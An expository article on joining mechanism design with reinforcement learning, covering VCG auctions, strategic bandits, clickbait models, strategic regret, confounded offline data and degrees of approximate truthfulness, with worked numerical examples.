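# Mechanism design with reinforcement learning: why truthfulness becomes approximate when agents shape the data

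## Mechanisms, learning algorithms and the case for joining them

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how to write rules that lead self-interested parties with private information to a good collective outcome. Auctions and voting systems are standard examples. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how a program can learn to make good decisions by trial and error in an initially unfamiliar environment. The two fields meet when a learning program depends on self-interested parties, who can change what it learns by changing the information they provide. Examples include sellers who write the product descriptions that a recommender ranks, advertisers who bid for space while the platform is still estimating click rates, and workers who compare a chatbot's answers.

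One name for work that combines mechanism design and reinforcement learning comes from *Strategic Interactive Decision-Making*, a talk Thomas Kleine Buening gave at the University of Chicago on 5 December 2024. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford. His argument in the talk draws on tools from both fields.

### Private information and truthful rules

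A mechanism is a rule that a designer announces in advance for turning the reports or actions of self-interested agents into a decision and sometimes payments. Designing one is difficult because each agent has private information, which economists call its type, and may lie about it when asked. For example, a user knows how much an hour of computing time is worth to them, and a seller knows how good their goods are.

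*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between the vocabularies of the two fields, defines a direct mechanism as two functions. One maps the reported types to an outcome, and the other maps them to a payment for each agent. An agent's utility is the outcome's true value to it minus its payment. The mechanism is truthful, or strategyproof, if honest reporting is best for each agent whatever the others report.

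A weaker requirement is that honesty be a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Honesty is then best for an agent as long as the others are honest too, but an agent who suspects they are not may have reason to lie. Under a truthful mechanism, agents do not need to guess what others will do. Designers usually also want individual rationality, which means that an honest agent does not lose by taking part, because otherwise agents with better alternatives will leave.

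Suppose three users want the same hour on a shared machine. The hour is worth 9 to user A, 6 to B and 4 to C, and each submits a sealed bid. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, based on work by three economists between 1961 and 1973, chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, then charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others. If everyone bids honestly, A gets the hour. Without A, B would have had it and the others would have been better off by 6, so A pays 6 and keeps a gain of 3. B and C pay nothing, because A would have won without them.

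The table shows what happens when one user changes its bid and the other two stay honest.

| User | True value | Bid | Result | Pays | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 9 (honest) | wins | 6 | 3 |
| A | 9 | 15 | wins | 6 | 3 |
| A | 9 | 5 | loses | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 (honest) | loses | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 10 | wins | 9 | −3 |
| B | 6 | 2 | loses | 0 | 0 |

A's bid determines whether A wins but has no effect on the price. A therefore gains nothing by overbidding, and underbidding can only make it lose an hour it would gladly have bought at 6. If B overbids enough to win, it pays 9 for something worth 6 to it. In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, A gains nothing by bidding its true value. It would rather bid slightly more than 6, but it can do so safely only if it knows what B will bid.

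The same reasoning covers any number of goods. Let W be the total reported value of the chosen outcome, vᵢ the part of it that agent i reports for itself, and W₋ᵢ the highest total the other agents could reach if i were absent. Agent i pays

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − (W − vᵢ).

For A this is 6 − (9 − 9) = 6. Subtracting the payment from the outcome's true value to i leaves that true value plus the outcome's reported value to everyone else, minus W₋ᵢ. W₋ᵢ depends only on the other agents' reports, so i cannot change it. The other two terms add up to the total that the rule maximises when i reports honestly, so i cannot do better by lying. Honest agents also never lose by taking part if their values are not negative, because adding an agent cannot lower the best achievable total.

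With several goods, the VCG payment no longer resembles a market price. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two items and three bidders. The first bidder values one item at 6, the second values the other at 5, and the third wants only the pair, which it values at 9. The first two bidders win, for a total value of 11. They pay 4 and 3, the loss each causes the other bidders, so the seller collects 7, less than the 9 the third bidder would have paid for the pair. VCG achieves honesty and efficiency, but it may reduce the seller's revenue.

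By the revelation principle, if a mechanism produces an outcome when its agents play an equilibrium, some direct mechanism produces the same outcome with honest reporting as an equilibrium. A designer can therefore search only among truthful rules without losing any of these outcomes. The proof constructs the direct mechanism from the agents' equilibrium play. For example, suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, and their values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. A designer who knows this can ask for the values and halve them, so that neither bidder has a reason to misstate its value as long as the other is honest. But the designer must know how the agents would play, which in this case depends on knowing how their values are distributed.

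Payments also matter because truthful rules can be hard to design without them. Gibbard and Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that if agents may hold any preferences and no money changes hands, a deterministic voting rule that can produce three or more outcomes is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship of one agent. Designers who cannot charge anyone therefore have to restrict the preferences or find a substitute for money.

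### Learning by trial and error

The simplest problem in reinforcement learning is the bandit, named after the slot machine. A learner faces K options, called arms, for T rounds. Each round it picks one arm and sees a noisy reward from that arm only. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of an advertising platform that shows one ad per page view and learns only whether the visitor clicked on that ad. The platform can keep showing an ad with a good record (exploitation) or try one it knows little about (exploration), and each trial of a poor ad costs money.

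One standard method, active arm elimination, handles this by trying all the arms in rotation and keeping a margin of error around each average. The margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of trials. Once two arms' averages differ by more than their combined margins, the learner permanently drops the worse arm. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, uses the same statistics but always picks the arm whose average plus margin is highest, which favors arms whose averages are still uncertain.

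In a Markov decision process (MDP), each action yields a reward and also affects the state in which the learner makes its next choice. A bandit is the special case with a single state, so the learner's actions never change its later options. Garrido-Merchán illustrates an MDP with a corridor of three cells, where a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. Entering the last cell earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The middle cell then has a value of about 0.98 and the first cell about 0.86. Calculating these values requires the success probability, which a reinforcement learner does not know and must estimate by walking.

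(Reinforcement learning textbooks call the decision maker itself the agent. In the joint field the decision maker is the learner, and the agents are the interested parties it deals with.)

The usual measure of failure is regret, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with the best decisions under full knowledge. In a bandit, it is the sum over rounds of the best arm's average reward minus the chosen arm's. Some regret is unavoidable because exploring means sometimes choosing worse arms, so algorithms are judged by how fast their regret grows with T.

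Regret of order √T is good because sampling noise prevents any learner from guaranteeing a lower order. The average of n noisy rewards misses the true mean by about 1/√n, so over T rounds no learner can reliably tell apart two arms whose means differ by less than about 1/√T. Choosing the worse of two such arms in every round produces regret of up to about T × 1/√T = √T. Regret per round still falls as T grows. If regret is exactly √T, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

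Regret of order T means that the average loss per round does not shrink toward zero as the learner gains experience. A learner that loses 0.05 units per round has lost 500 units after 10,000 rounds and 50,000 after a million. Picking arms at random also gives regret of order T in any problem where the choice matters, so by this measure an algorithm with linear regret is in the same class as random choice.

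### What strategic classification leaves out

Machine learning already had a theory of people who game algorithms before Kleine Buening's talk. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of that theory by Podimata (2025), traces the model of strategic classification to a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. In the model's basic form, a decision maker announces a classifier, such as a rule for granting loans. Each agent sees the rule and its own true features, then chooses which features to present. It alters its features as long as the gain from a better result exceeds the loss from altering them. The decision maker's task is to choose a rule that classifies well after everyone has responded.

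According to the talk's abstract, in the University of Chicago's *Strategic Interactive Decision-Making* (2024), this "paints an incomplete picture". Outside the model, algorithms and agents often interact repeatedly, the environment is unknown and changing, and agents look ahead and compete. A model of an applicant who alters a form once, facing a fixed classifier, poorly describes a seller who has dealt with the same platform every day for years.

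*Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) combines mechanism design and online learning in a model of a recommendation platform. In each round a user arrives, and each of K sellers privately sees how relevant its item is to that user. Every seller reports a description of its item, true or inflated, and the platform recommends one item. The platform's reward depends on the item's true features, which it never sees, through weights it does not know. Each seller wants to be picked as often as possible over all T rounds, so it can plan ahead, and only the platform's selection rule limits how far it may exaggerate. Success is measured by strategic regret, which is the platform's regret when sellers respond to its algorithm in equilibrium instead of behaving honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for algorithms that keep this regret low in every equilibrium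 they induce.

The complaint is fair as a description of the original model but too strong as a description of the literature. Podimata also sets out an online version of strategic classification that runs over T rounds. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studied repeated play in which the learner knows neither the agents' true features nor their costs of manipulation. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) models an agent who returns and maximises a discounted sum of future payoffs. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) lets one agent's manipulation affect another's result, so that the agents play a game among themselves. Each feature on the talk's list had appeared in strategic classification by the time of the talk, so the bandit model's contribution is to combine them.

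It also restrains lying in a different way, which seems the more important difference. In strategic classification, agents are deterred mostly by costs from outside the mechanism, such as the fee for opening another credit account. Sellers can exaggerate for free, so any penalty has to come from the mechanism. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that they can reward truthfulness without payments only because the same agents keep coming back, which lets the platform withhold future benefits from them. *COBRA* (2025), a later bandit algorithm for strategic agents, is also distinguished from strategic classification as a repeated game without money.

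### Withstanding gaming and removing the reason for it

Kleine Buening gave the program two aims: algorithms that are robust against strategic behaviour, and algorithms that give agents an incentive to act in line with the system's goals. A design can be robust against strategic behaviour without giving agents that incentive.

Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with a true credit score of at least 660. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant and each point of artificial inflation costs 0.02, so nobody will inflate their score by more than 50 points. If the lender announces a cutoff of 660, everyone with a true score of at least 610 gets in. If it announces 710 instead, the right people get in, because anyone below 660 would have to inflate by more than 50 points. But this accuracy depends on misreporting. Successful applicants with true scores between 660 and 710 had to inflate them, and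 anyone in that range who reported honestly was turned away.

*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) proves that three standard bandit algorithms, including UCB, tolerate limited manipulation. Each arm can inflate its own reward up to a fixed total budget, as a restaurant does when it offers discounts to earn better ratings. The learner's regret is then of order B or K ln T, whichever is larger, where B is the arms' combined budget, K is the number of arms and T is the number of rounds. As long as B grows more slowly than T, the learner still ends up choosing the best arm almost all the time, because the arms run out of budget. Under UCB, however, an arm's best strategy, whatever the others do, is to spend its whole budget the first time the learner picks it.

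This result is useful in practice because platforms can keep the simple algorithms they probably already use. Its weakness is that it assumes a limited budget for manipulation. Discounts cost a restaurant money, but a seller can inflate a product description for almost nothing, and the ordinary algorithms fail outright when manipulation is free and unlimited.

Incentive alignment aims to remove the motive to manipulate. VCG is the model case because no false bid benefits the bidder, so the mechanism needs no defence against false bids. But aligned behaviour need not be literally honest. Podimata separates gaming from improvement. A student who changes schools for a better class rank has gamed the admissions rule, while one who studies more has become a better candidate, and a good rule would encourage studying. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine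 Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes a related case, in which a platform likes clicks but dislikes a gap between an item's click rate and its true value. With one natural way of weighing the two, the platform's ideal click rate for an item of value 0.8 is 0.88, so it prefers that the seller exaggerate the item's value by exactly a tenth.

### Agents with goals and attackers with budgets

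Computer scientists also model bad data by assuming an adversary. Lykouris and colleagues let an attacker alter the rewards in a bandit problem, with total corruption over the whole run limited to C. They built an algorithm that does not need to know C beforehand and whose regret grows in proportion to it. Their leading example is click fraud, in which bots cause an advertiser's ad to be shown but do not click on it, so that the ad looks worthless and a competitor's ad replaces it.

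The corruption model does not represent what the bots' owner wants. It assumes the worst that could happen within the budget, so its guarantee holds whether the cause is malice, an accident or construction work outside a restaurant. Strategic agents are a narrower case because they pursue goals of their own. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) gives the examples of students who game their test scores and spammers who disguise their emails, neither of whom want to damage the classifier for its own sake. *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (2021) distinguishes corruption from strategic behaviour by goal and by coordination. Under corruption, the attacker aims to maximise the learner's regret, whereas a strategic arm wants only to maximise its own selections and responds to the other arms without anyone directing them all.

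Knowing the manipulator's goal helps the learner a great deal in one respect. Against an unrestricted attacker, corruption of order ln T can be enough to push UCB into regret of order T, and ln T is only about 14 for a million rounds. The attacker makes the best arm look bad in a few early trials, and the algorithm largely abandons it. A self-interested arm would never do this to itself, and in the model of Feng and colleagues it cannot alter its rivals' rewards. A poor arm can only make itself look good, which is much less efficient, so their algorithms tolerate any manipulation budget that grows more slowly than T.

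In another respect the strategic setting is harder. Guarantees against corruption are useful only when the corruption is limited, and the 2024 bandit model does not limit corruption by the sellers. The one earlier result on corrupted descriptions that Kleine Buening and colleagues cite has regret proportional to the total corruption multiplied by √T. If sellers exaggerate by a constant amount in every round, total corruption is of order T and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so defence alone gives no useful guarantee. The learner has to use the agents' incentives, which an adversary model leaves out, to change how they behave.

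### When the rule itself has to be learned

Others have made arguments similar to Kleine Buening's for joining the fields. Song (2026), in *Designing Incentives for Networked Multi-agent Systems*, argues that mechanisms from theory may struggle in complex, changing environments, while learning systems with hand-made rewards have no theoretical guarantee of where they will end up. Wu (2025), in the doctoral dissertation *Towards a Theory of Strategic Alignment*, divides the subject into decisions that people respond to strategically and data that people supply strategically. Wu's support is not quite independent, since Wu's adviser, Haifeng Xu, co-wrote three of the bandit papers above. The idea also appears in work on training language models on human judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that such feedback "is elicited through a mechanism, not passively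 observed", and that the people who give it may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated.

The machine-hour auction shows why combining mechanism design with learning is hard. It was truthful because A's bid could not affect the price A paid. Suppose the platform now sells an hour every day and learns what to charge by setting a minimum price at 80 percent of the highest bid it has seen. If A honestly bids 9, it pays 6 on the first day and 7.20 on every day after that. If A bids 6.50 each day, it still wins, the minimum stays at 5.20, and A keeps paying 6. Underbidding therefore saves A 1.20 a day from the second day on. Each day's sale, taken alone, still follows a rule under which no false bid is profitable, but A's bid now affects its later prices through the data the platform learns from.

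Few pricing rules are cruder than this one, and a platform could promise to ignore past bids. In many of the problems above, however, it would then have nothing to learn from. The question is how much of exact truthfulness survives when the platform must learn the rule from data that the agents supply.

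## How agents shape the data a learner sees

An agent's potential gain from shaping a learner's data depends on what the agent controls, what it wants and what the learner can check afterwards. The table gives one case for each main channel.

| What the agent controls | Case | What the learner can check | What the agent wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features of its item | A restaurant lists dishes it rarely serves | Diners' satisfaction, with noise | More recommendations |
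| Features of itself | A volunteer in a drug trial invents an allergy | How the chosen treatment works, but not whether the allergy is real | The treatment that looks best now |
| Click-rate | A host posts a flattering photo of a flat | The share of viewers who click, and guests' satisfaction | More clicks |
| Reported rewards | A franchisee passes on part of its takings | Only the amount it passes on | To keep as much as possible |
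| Preference labels | A rater favors answers that suit their politics | Other raters' labels, but rarely a correct answer | A model that shares their views |
| Bids | An advertiser bids less than a click is worth to it | Clicks, but not their worth to the advertiser | Cheap clicks |
| Its own actions | A chief executive decides how hard to work | Company results, which also have other causes | High pay for little effort |

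An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that machine learning systems already combine signals from several of these channels, including bids, clicks and preference labels, into collective decisions, often without anyone examining the rule that combines them.

### What the learner can check

A seller's report is easiest to check when the outcome depends on the truth rather than the report. A restaurant can invent a menu, but diners judge the food they get, so a delivery platform can compare the restaurant's promises with its customers' satisfaction. *COBRA* adds a second comparison by predicting how well a seller's item should do from other sellers' records, which the seller cannot influence. This works only if the others sell something similar. If one restaurant on the platform serves Ethiopian food and the rest serve pizza, the pizza records are of little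 use in predicting how an Ethiopian menu should do, and in the worst cases the algorithm guarantees nothing meaningful.

A check on averages can also miss a lie, as a variant of an example by Kleine Buening and colleagues shows. One seller's item is worth 1 to a random half of users and 0 to the rest, while a rival's item is worth 0.25 to everyone. The first seller can tell which kind of user has arrived but always reports 0.5. The platform therefore recommends this seller to everyone, and the average reward is 0.5, as reported. An honest item that satisfies every user with probability one half would produce the same data. Yet the platform loses 0.25 on each user who values the first seller's item at 0, or 0.125 per round on average. The lie works only if the seller understates the item's value to the users it suits, which Kleine Buening and colleagues have to rule out by assumption.

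The learner has the least information when agents report the rewards themselves. Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025), in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, study arms that receive a reward, keep part of it and disclose the rest. The learner never sees the full amount, so it relies on competition between the arms. Their mechanism has an equilibrium in which every arm discloses as much as it can and the learner's average reward approaches the second-highest average among the arms. The winner of the machine-hour auction likewise paid the second-highest bid.

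Reports can also determine which data the learner collects. *MESHA* (Li and Zhong, 2026) describes a hiring platform with a fixed number of interviews to divide among candidates. The leading methods favor interviewing candidates whose profiles reveal most about how the platform should weigh different qualities. Weaker candidates can coordinate their false profiles so that the best candidate's profile lies between theirs and adds no new information. The best candidate then gets no interviews. Li and Zhong prove that no statistical test on the profiles alone can detect this, and their own algorithm interviews all remaining candidates equally often.

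An agent's goals affect how it uses a channel. A patient who visits once will lie only if lying benefits them immediately, whereas a seller who cares about total recommendations over a year can accept a loss today. A job candidate gains nothing from an interview unless it leads to an offer. In *Learning to Lead* (2025), a single far-sighted agent uses two channels together, misreporting its type and choosing misleading actions to increase its long-run reward.

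### Strategic regret

Ordinary regret takes the data as given. If agents choose the data in response to the algorithm, a measure of regret needs an assumption about what they will choose. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the learner first announces its algorithm M and that the agents then settle into a Nash equilibrium σ of the game M creates. The strategic regret is

R(M, σ) = E[ Σₜ (true reward of the best arm in round t − true reward of the chosen arm) ],

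where the sum runs over all T rounds and the agents play σ. The true rewards count here even if the learner sees only false descriptions.

One set of rules can have several equilibria. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) gives a simple example in which several parties face the same bandit and could share what they find. If each explores on its own and shares nothing, none gains by changing its behavior alone. It is also an equilibrium for one party to explore and publish everything while the rest use its results and contribute nothing. All of them might do better by sharing the work, but they don't share it in either equilibrium.

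In their earlier work on clickbait, Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore define two versions of the measure. Strong strategic regret is the regret in the worst equilibrium:

R⁺(M) = max R(M, σ) over all equilibria σ of M.

Weak strategic regret, R⁻(M), is the minimum over the same equilibria. Suppose an algorithm has one equilibrium with a regret of 500 and another with a regret of 50,000. A designer who cannot choose between them can guarantee only 50,000, so upper bounds are most useful for strong regret. Proofs that an algorithm fails are most convincing for weak regret, because they show that even the best equilibrium has high regret.

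Both versions require an equilibrium, which may not exist when a tiny change in a seller's behaviour can move it from receiving every recommendation to receiving none. In the clickbait paper, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove separately for each algorithm that an equilibrium exists. To play an equilibrium, real sellers would also need to know the algorithm and a good deal about their rivals, so in both of their bandit papers the researchers also simulate sellers who adjust by trial and error.

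### Why knowing the right weights does not help

An incentive-unaware learner treats the data agents supply as honest. To show that wrong estimates from false data are not the main reason such a learner fails, Kleine Buening and colleagues begin their 2024 analysis with a learner that has nothing to estimate. It is given θ*, the weights that turn an item's features into the reward a user can expect. In each round, it uses these weights to score every item from its seller's description and recommends the item with the highest score, breaking ties at random. If sellers were honest, this greedy rule would always recommend an item with the highest expected reward.

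Let x̃ be the highest-scoring description the model allows. The claim is that in the only equilibrium, every seller sends x̃ in every round. The proof shows that under any other pattern of reports, some seller would want to change their report.

1. Suppose that in some round one seller's score is below the highest. That seller has no chance of selection. If it sent x̃, it would at worst tie with all the others, so its chance would be at least 1/K, where K is the number of sellers.
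2. Suppose instead that all the scores are equal in every round, but in some round they are lower than the score of x̃. Each seller then has a chance of 1/K in that round, and any one of them could raise its own chance to 1 by sending x̃.

With five sellers, the change in the first case raises a seller's chance of winning the round from zero to at least 20 percent, and in the second from 20 to 100 percent. The only remaining pattern is that every seller sends x̃. No seller wants to deviate from it, because a less attractive description would lose the round.

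The published proof does not discuss deals in which sellers take turns winning, but these fail too. A seller that always sends x̃ has at least a 1/K chance of winning every remaining round, so no seller will accept less. The sellers' chances add up to 1, so none can get more than 1/K either, which leaves nothing to reward a seller for waiting.

Because all the descriptions are now identical, the greedy learner chooses at random. Suppose one of five items is worth 0.9 to users and the other four are worth 0.4. A random recommendation is worth 0.5 on average, so the platform loses 0.4 per round relative to recommending the best item, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. Random choice always gives regret of order T when the items differ in value. The platform sees that most of its recommendations disappoint, but the greedy rule never uses past rewards, so a seller whose item keeps disappointing is as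 likely as any other to be recommended in the next round.

LinUCB, a version of UCB for unknown weights, does use past rewards. It fits one set of weights to all the descriptions and rewards so far, then picks the description with the highest sum of estimated reward and margin of error. If x̃ₜ is the description that maximises this sum in a given round, the two cases apply again with x̃ₜ in place of x̃. A seller's earlier reports may have changed which description is best now, but the seller can always switch to it. So all the sellers send the same description, and LinUCB also chooses at random. It cannot learn from disappointing rewards which seller to avoid, because it attributes rewards to features and not to sellers. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, the same argument applies to the algorithm designed for corrupted descriptions, whose guarantee assumed that total corruption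 was limited.

The result depends heavily on sellers being able to lie without penalty and almost without limit. If every seller could raise its score by at most 0.1, all would add the full 0.1, the ranking would stay correct, and the greedy learner would still recommend the best item. The result also assumes that any seller can imitate the ideal description. If photographs or official records made some claims impossible, the scores would no longer all tie, but the seller with the most room to exaggerate might win instead of the one with the best item.

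Standard algorithms can also fail when the false reports come from users. *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (Hu and Duan, 2025) models patients who arrive one at a time, describe their symptoms and history, and receive one of several treatments. The hospital wants to try less-established treatments now so that it can treat later patients better, but each patient wants whatever looks best today. Under UCB-family algorithms, patients can predict which treatment each description will lead to and give the description that gets them the treatment they want. Thompson sampling is less predictable because it chooses each treatment with the probability that it is the best one, but a patient can still improve the odds by lying. Both approaches have linear regret in the worst case.

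One way to avoid this is to ignore the patient's description while exploring. Patients then have no reason to lie, but regret is of order T^(2/3). For a million patients, that is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for regret of order √T. Hu and Duan instead adjust Thompson sampling's probabilities just enough that no patient expects to gain by lying, and prove regret of order ln T. Exact honesty is easier to achieve here than with sellers because each patient appears only once and judges the treatments by the hospital's published estimates.

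### Clickbait without false data

In the clickbait model, the learner fails even though nobody gives it false data. Each seller chooses its item's click-rate s, the probability that a user who sees the item will click on it, by making the title and picture more or less enticing. The item's true value μ is fixed, and the platform gets a noisy observation of it only after a click. Over time the platform can learn both s and μ accurately.

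Kleine Buening and colleagues let the platform's utility from showing an item be

u(s, μ) = sμ − λ(s − μ)².

The first term rewards clicks on valuable items. The second penalizes a mismatch between the item's appeal and its value, with weight λ. For a given μ, utility is highest when μ − 2λ(s − μ) = 0, which gives s = μ(1 + 1/(2λ)).

When λ = 5 and the best item has μ = 0.8, the platform's preferred click-rate is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, and its utility is 0.88 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.08² = 0.704 − 0.032 = 0.672. A click-rate equal to the item's value would give a utility of 0.64. If everyone who sees the item clicks on it, utility is 0.8 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.6.

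Now suppose the platform knows every item's value exactly and always shows the best one. The seller of that item is selected in all T rounds, so it expects sT clicks and sets s to 1. The platform then gets 0.6 per round, whereas the best item would give it 0.672 at the preferred click-rate. Strategic regret in this model is the difference, which is 0.072 per round, or 720 over 10,000 rounds. The paper puts the loss at 0.1 or more, but its formula gives 0.072. More data on μ would not help, because the platform already knows it.

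Suppose the platform also knows the click-rates and always shows the item with the highest utility. Competition then limits the best seller, but perhaps not by much. A rival with a true value of 0.7 can offer the platform at most 0.5145, by choosing its own preferred click-rate of 0.77. The best seller still beats that with a click-rate of 1, so the platform's loss remains 0.072 per round. A rival reduces this loss only if its true value is above about 0.756. At a value of 0.78, the rival can offer 0.639, and the best seller has to lower its click-rate to about 0.96 to match it, which reduces the platform's loss to about 0.033.

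In general, the loss per round is at least the smaller of two quantities: the platform's loss when the best item's click-rate rises to 1, and the best item's lead over its closest rival when both sellers act as the platform would like. Both are constants, so regret is linear in every equilibrium unless one of them is zero. This assumes the platform breaks ties in favor of the better item. If it breaks them at random, an exact equilibrium usually does not exist, because the best seller always wants to move a little closer to the tie without reaching it. There are still near-equilibria with linear regret.

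Both bandits fail because their rules do not make a seller's future selections depend on its conduct. Better information would not help, since the greedy learner already has the right weights and the clickbait platform already has full information. Kleine Buening and colleagues fix both by threatening to exclude sellers whose results do not fit their claims or whose click-rates stray too far from the preferred rate.

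### Data that agents have already shaped

A bandit learner collects its own data, but many organisations start with stored records, in which people have already responded to the policy in force at the time. Yu, Yang and Fan (2022), in *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry*, model this situation as a strategic MDP, in which a decision maker, the principal, deals with a new agent at each step.

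1. The principal observes the state s and takes an action a.
2. An agent arrives with a private type i and takes the hidden action b that maximises its own immediate reward, given s, a and i.
3. The principal sees an observation o that depends on the agent's type and action.
4. The principal receives the reward r = R*(s, a, o) + g, where R* is an unknown function and g is a disturbance with mean zero that depends partly on the agent's type.
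5. The state changes in a way that also depends partly on the type.

For example, a shop recommends a product, but the customer buys something else they prefer, and the purchase affects both the shop's revenue and its stock for the next customer.

The records contain s, a, o and r but not the agent's type, which is a confounder because it affects both o and r. Omitting it makes the observation o look more or less important than it is, and a larger dataset does not remove this error.

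A simplified version of the paper's exam example shows how this happens. A school sometimes announces in advance what an exam will cover. When it does, every student studies that material and scores 20 points higher. A student's later grade is half the exam score, plus 10 for strong students and minus 10 for weak ones. The school does not record which students are strong. With equal numbers of strong and weak students, the averages are as follows.

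| Student (not in the records) | Announcement | Exam score | Later grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | No | 50 | 15 |
| Strong | No | 70 | 45 |
| Weak | Yes | 70 | 25 |
| Strong | Yes | 90 | 55 |

A line fitted to the scores and grades has a slope of 1, so each extra exam point seems to add a full point to the later grade. The true effect is half a point. High scorers also tend to be strong students, so the slope includes the effect of their ability. A school that relied on this slope would expect an announcement to raise later grades by 20 points, when the real gain is 10.

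An instrumental variable can correct the estimate. Such a variable changes the observation, is unrelated to the hidden type, and affects the outcome only through the observation. The announcement qualifies if the school decided whether to make it without considering which students were strong. Average scores are 80 with an announcement and 60 without, and average grades are 40 and 30 respectively. Dividing the difference in grades by the difference in scores gives 10/20 = 0.5, the true effect, without the school having to identify the strong students.

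Yu and colleagues prove that the principal's recorded states and actions can serve as instruments in a strategic MDP. For any given state and action, the disturbance g averages to zero, so the correct reward function must satisfy

E[ r − R*(s, a, o) | s, a ] = 0.

The learner looks for functions that satisfy this condition, and for similar functions that describe how the state changes. In a strategic MDP, the principal acts without seeing the agent's type, so its own actions can serve as instruments. Other work on hidden confounders needs an instrument from outside. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) covers cases where the hidden information may have influenced the recorded actions, as when a doctor acts on an impression that never enters the file. The instrument must then be something else that changed the doctor's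 actions.

This requires each agent's type to be independent of the other agents' types and of everything the principal has seen and done so far. The assumption is reasonable for a stream of unrelated customers. Yu and colleagues suggest it can also hold for one job candidate over several interviews, if each interview tests a different ability. That seems doubtful, because people who do well in one interview often do well in the next, and the interviewer's later decisions depend on the earlier results.

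The stored data may also cover some choices poorly. PLAN, the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, therefore keeps every model that fits the data reasonably well and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. With K recorded sequences, the policy's loss compared with the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the loss takes four times as much data. This guarantee holds only if the records cover the situations that the best policy would lead to and the principal's actions changed the observations enough to be informative. If every past exam had come with the same announcement, the school could not have made the calculation above.

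For PLAN, Yu and colleagues also assume that the principal knows how common each type of agent is in the target population, what each type wants and how it will respond. The principal learns from the stored data how observations affect rewards and later states, but the method does not learn the agents' motives.

*The Sample Complexity of Online Strategic Decision Making with Information Asymmetry* (Hu, Ai and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a principal that learns while it acts. The principal's choices depend on earlier results, so the statistical arguments for independent records no longer apply, but its actions still serve as instruments. About 1/ε² samples are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, which matches the rate for stored data. In one example, shareholders set a chief executive's pay without seeing how hard the executive works or the staff morale that this effort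 affects. In another, a designer runs cheap experiments on language models to develop a mechanism for people. The designer must correct for the differences between the two populations, which requires knowing in advance what the people are like.

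## Why noise makes truthfulness approximate

A learner that depends on strategic agents for its data can rarely make every lie unprofitable, so most mechanisms in this field limit how much an agent can gain by lying. Researchers usually write this limit as ε. How much protection a given ε provides depends on what the other agents do and on whether ε covers one round or the whole run.

### Degrees of approximate truthfulness

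Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026), in *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, use the strongest of the usual definitions. In their model, producers with private costs each submit one bid, which stands for all T rounds. Let Uᵢ(b) be producer i's total utility if it bids b, and let kᵢ be its true cost. The mechanism is ε-approximately truthful if

E[Uᵢ(kᵢ)] ≥ E[Uᵢ(b)] − ε

for every false bid b and any bids by the other producers. Honesty is then an ε-dominant strategy, and setting ε to zero gives exact truthfulness.

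An ε-Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone while the others keep to their equilibrium strategies. If honesty is an ε-Nash equilibrium, an agent who expects the others to lie has no guarantee that its own gain from lying is at most ε.

*VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) defines two versions of truthfulness that limit only how fast the gain from lying grows. A mechanism is asymptotically truthful if an agent's expected total gain from lying grows more slowly than T, whatever the others do. It is asymptotically Nash incentive-compatible if this holds when the others are honest.

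| Notion | What the other agents may do | Most that a lie can gain in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful | Anything | Nothing |
| ε-approximately truthful | Anything | ε |
| Asymptotically truthful | Anything | An amount that grows more slowly than T |
| Honesty is a Nash equilibrium | Report honestly | Nothing |
| Honesty is an ε-Nash equilibrium | Report honestly | ε |
| Asymptotically Nash incentive-compatible | Report honestly | An amount that grows more slowly than T |

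A guarantee that holds whatever the other agents do also holds when they are honest, but one that holds when they are honest can fail badly when they are not. Suppose a platform pays workers 1 each time their grade for an answer matches the majority's grade, and every worker can see the correct grade. If the others report the correct grade, reporting it is also the best choice for each worker, so honesty is an exact Nash equilibrium. But if the others mark everything "good", an honest worker earns nothing on bad answers and could earn the full payment of 1 on each by doing the same.

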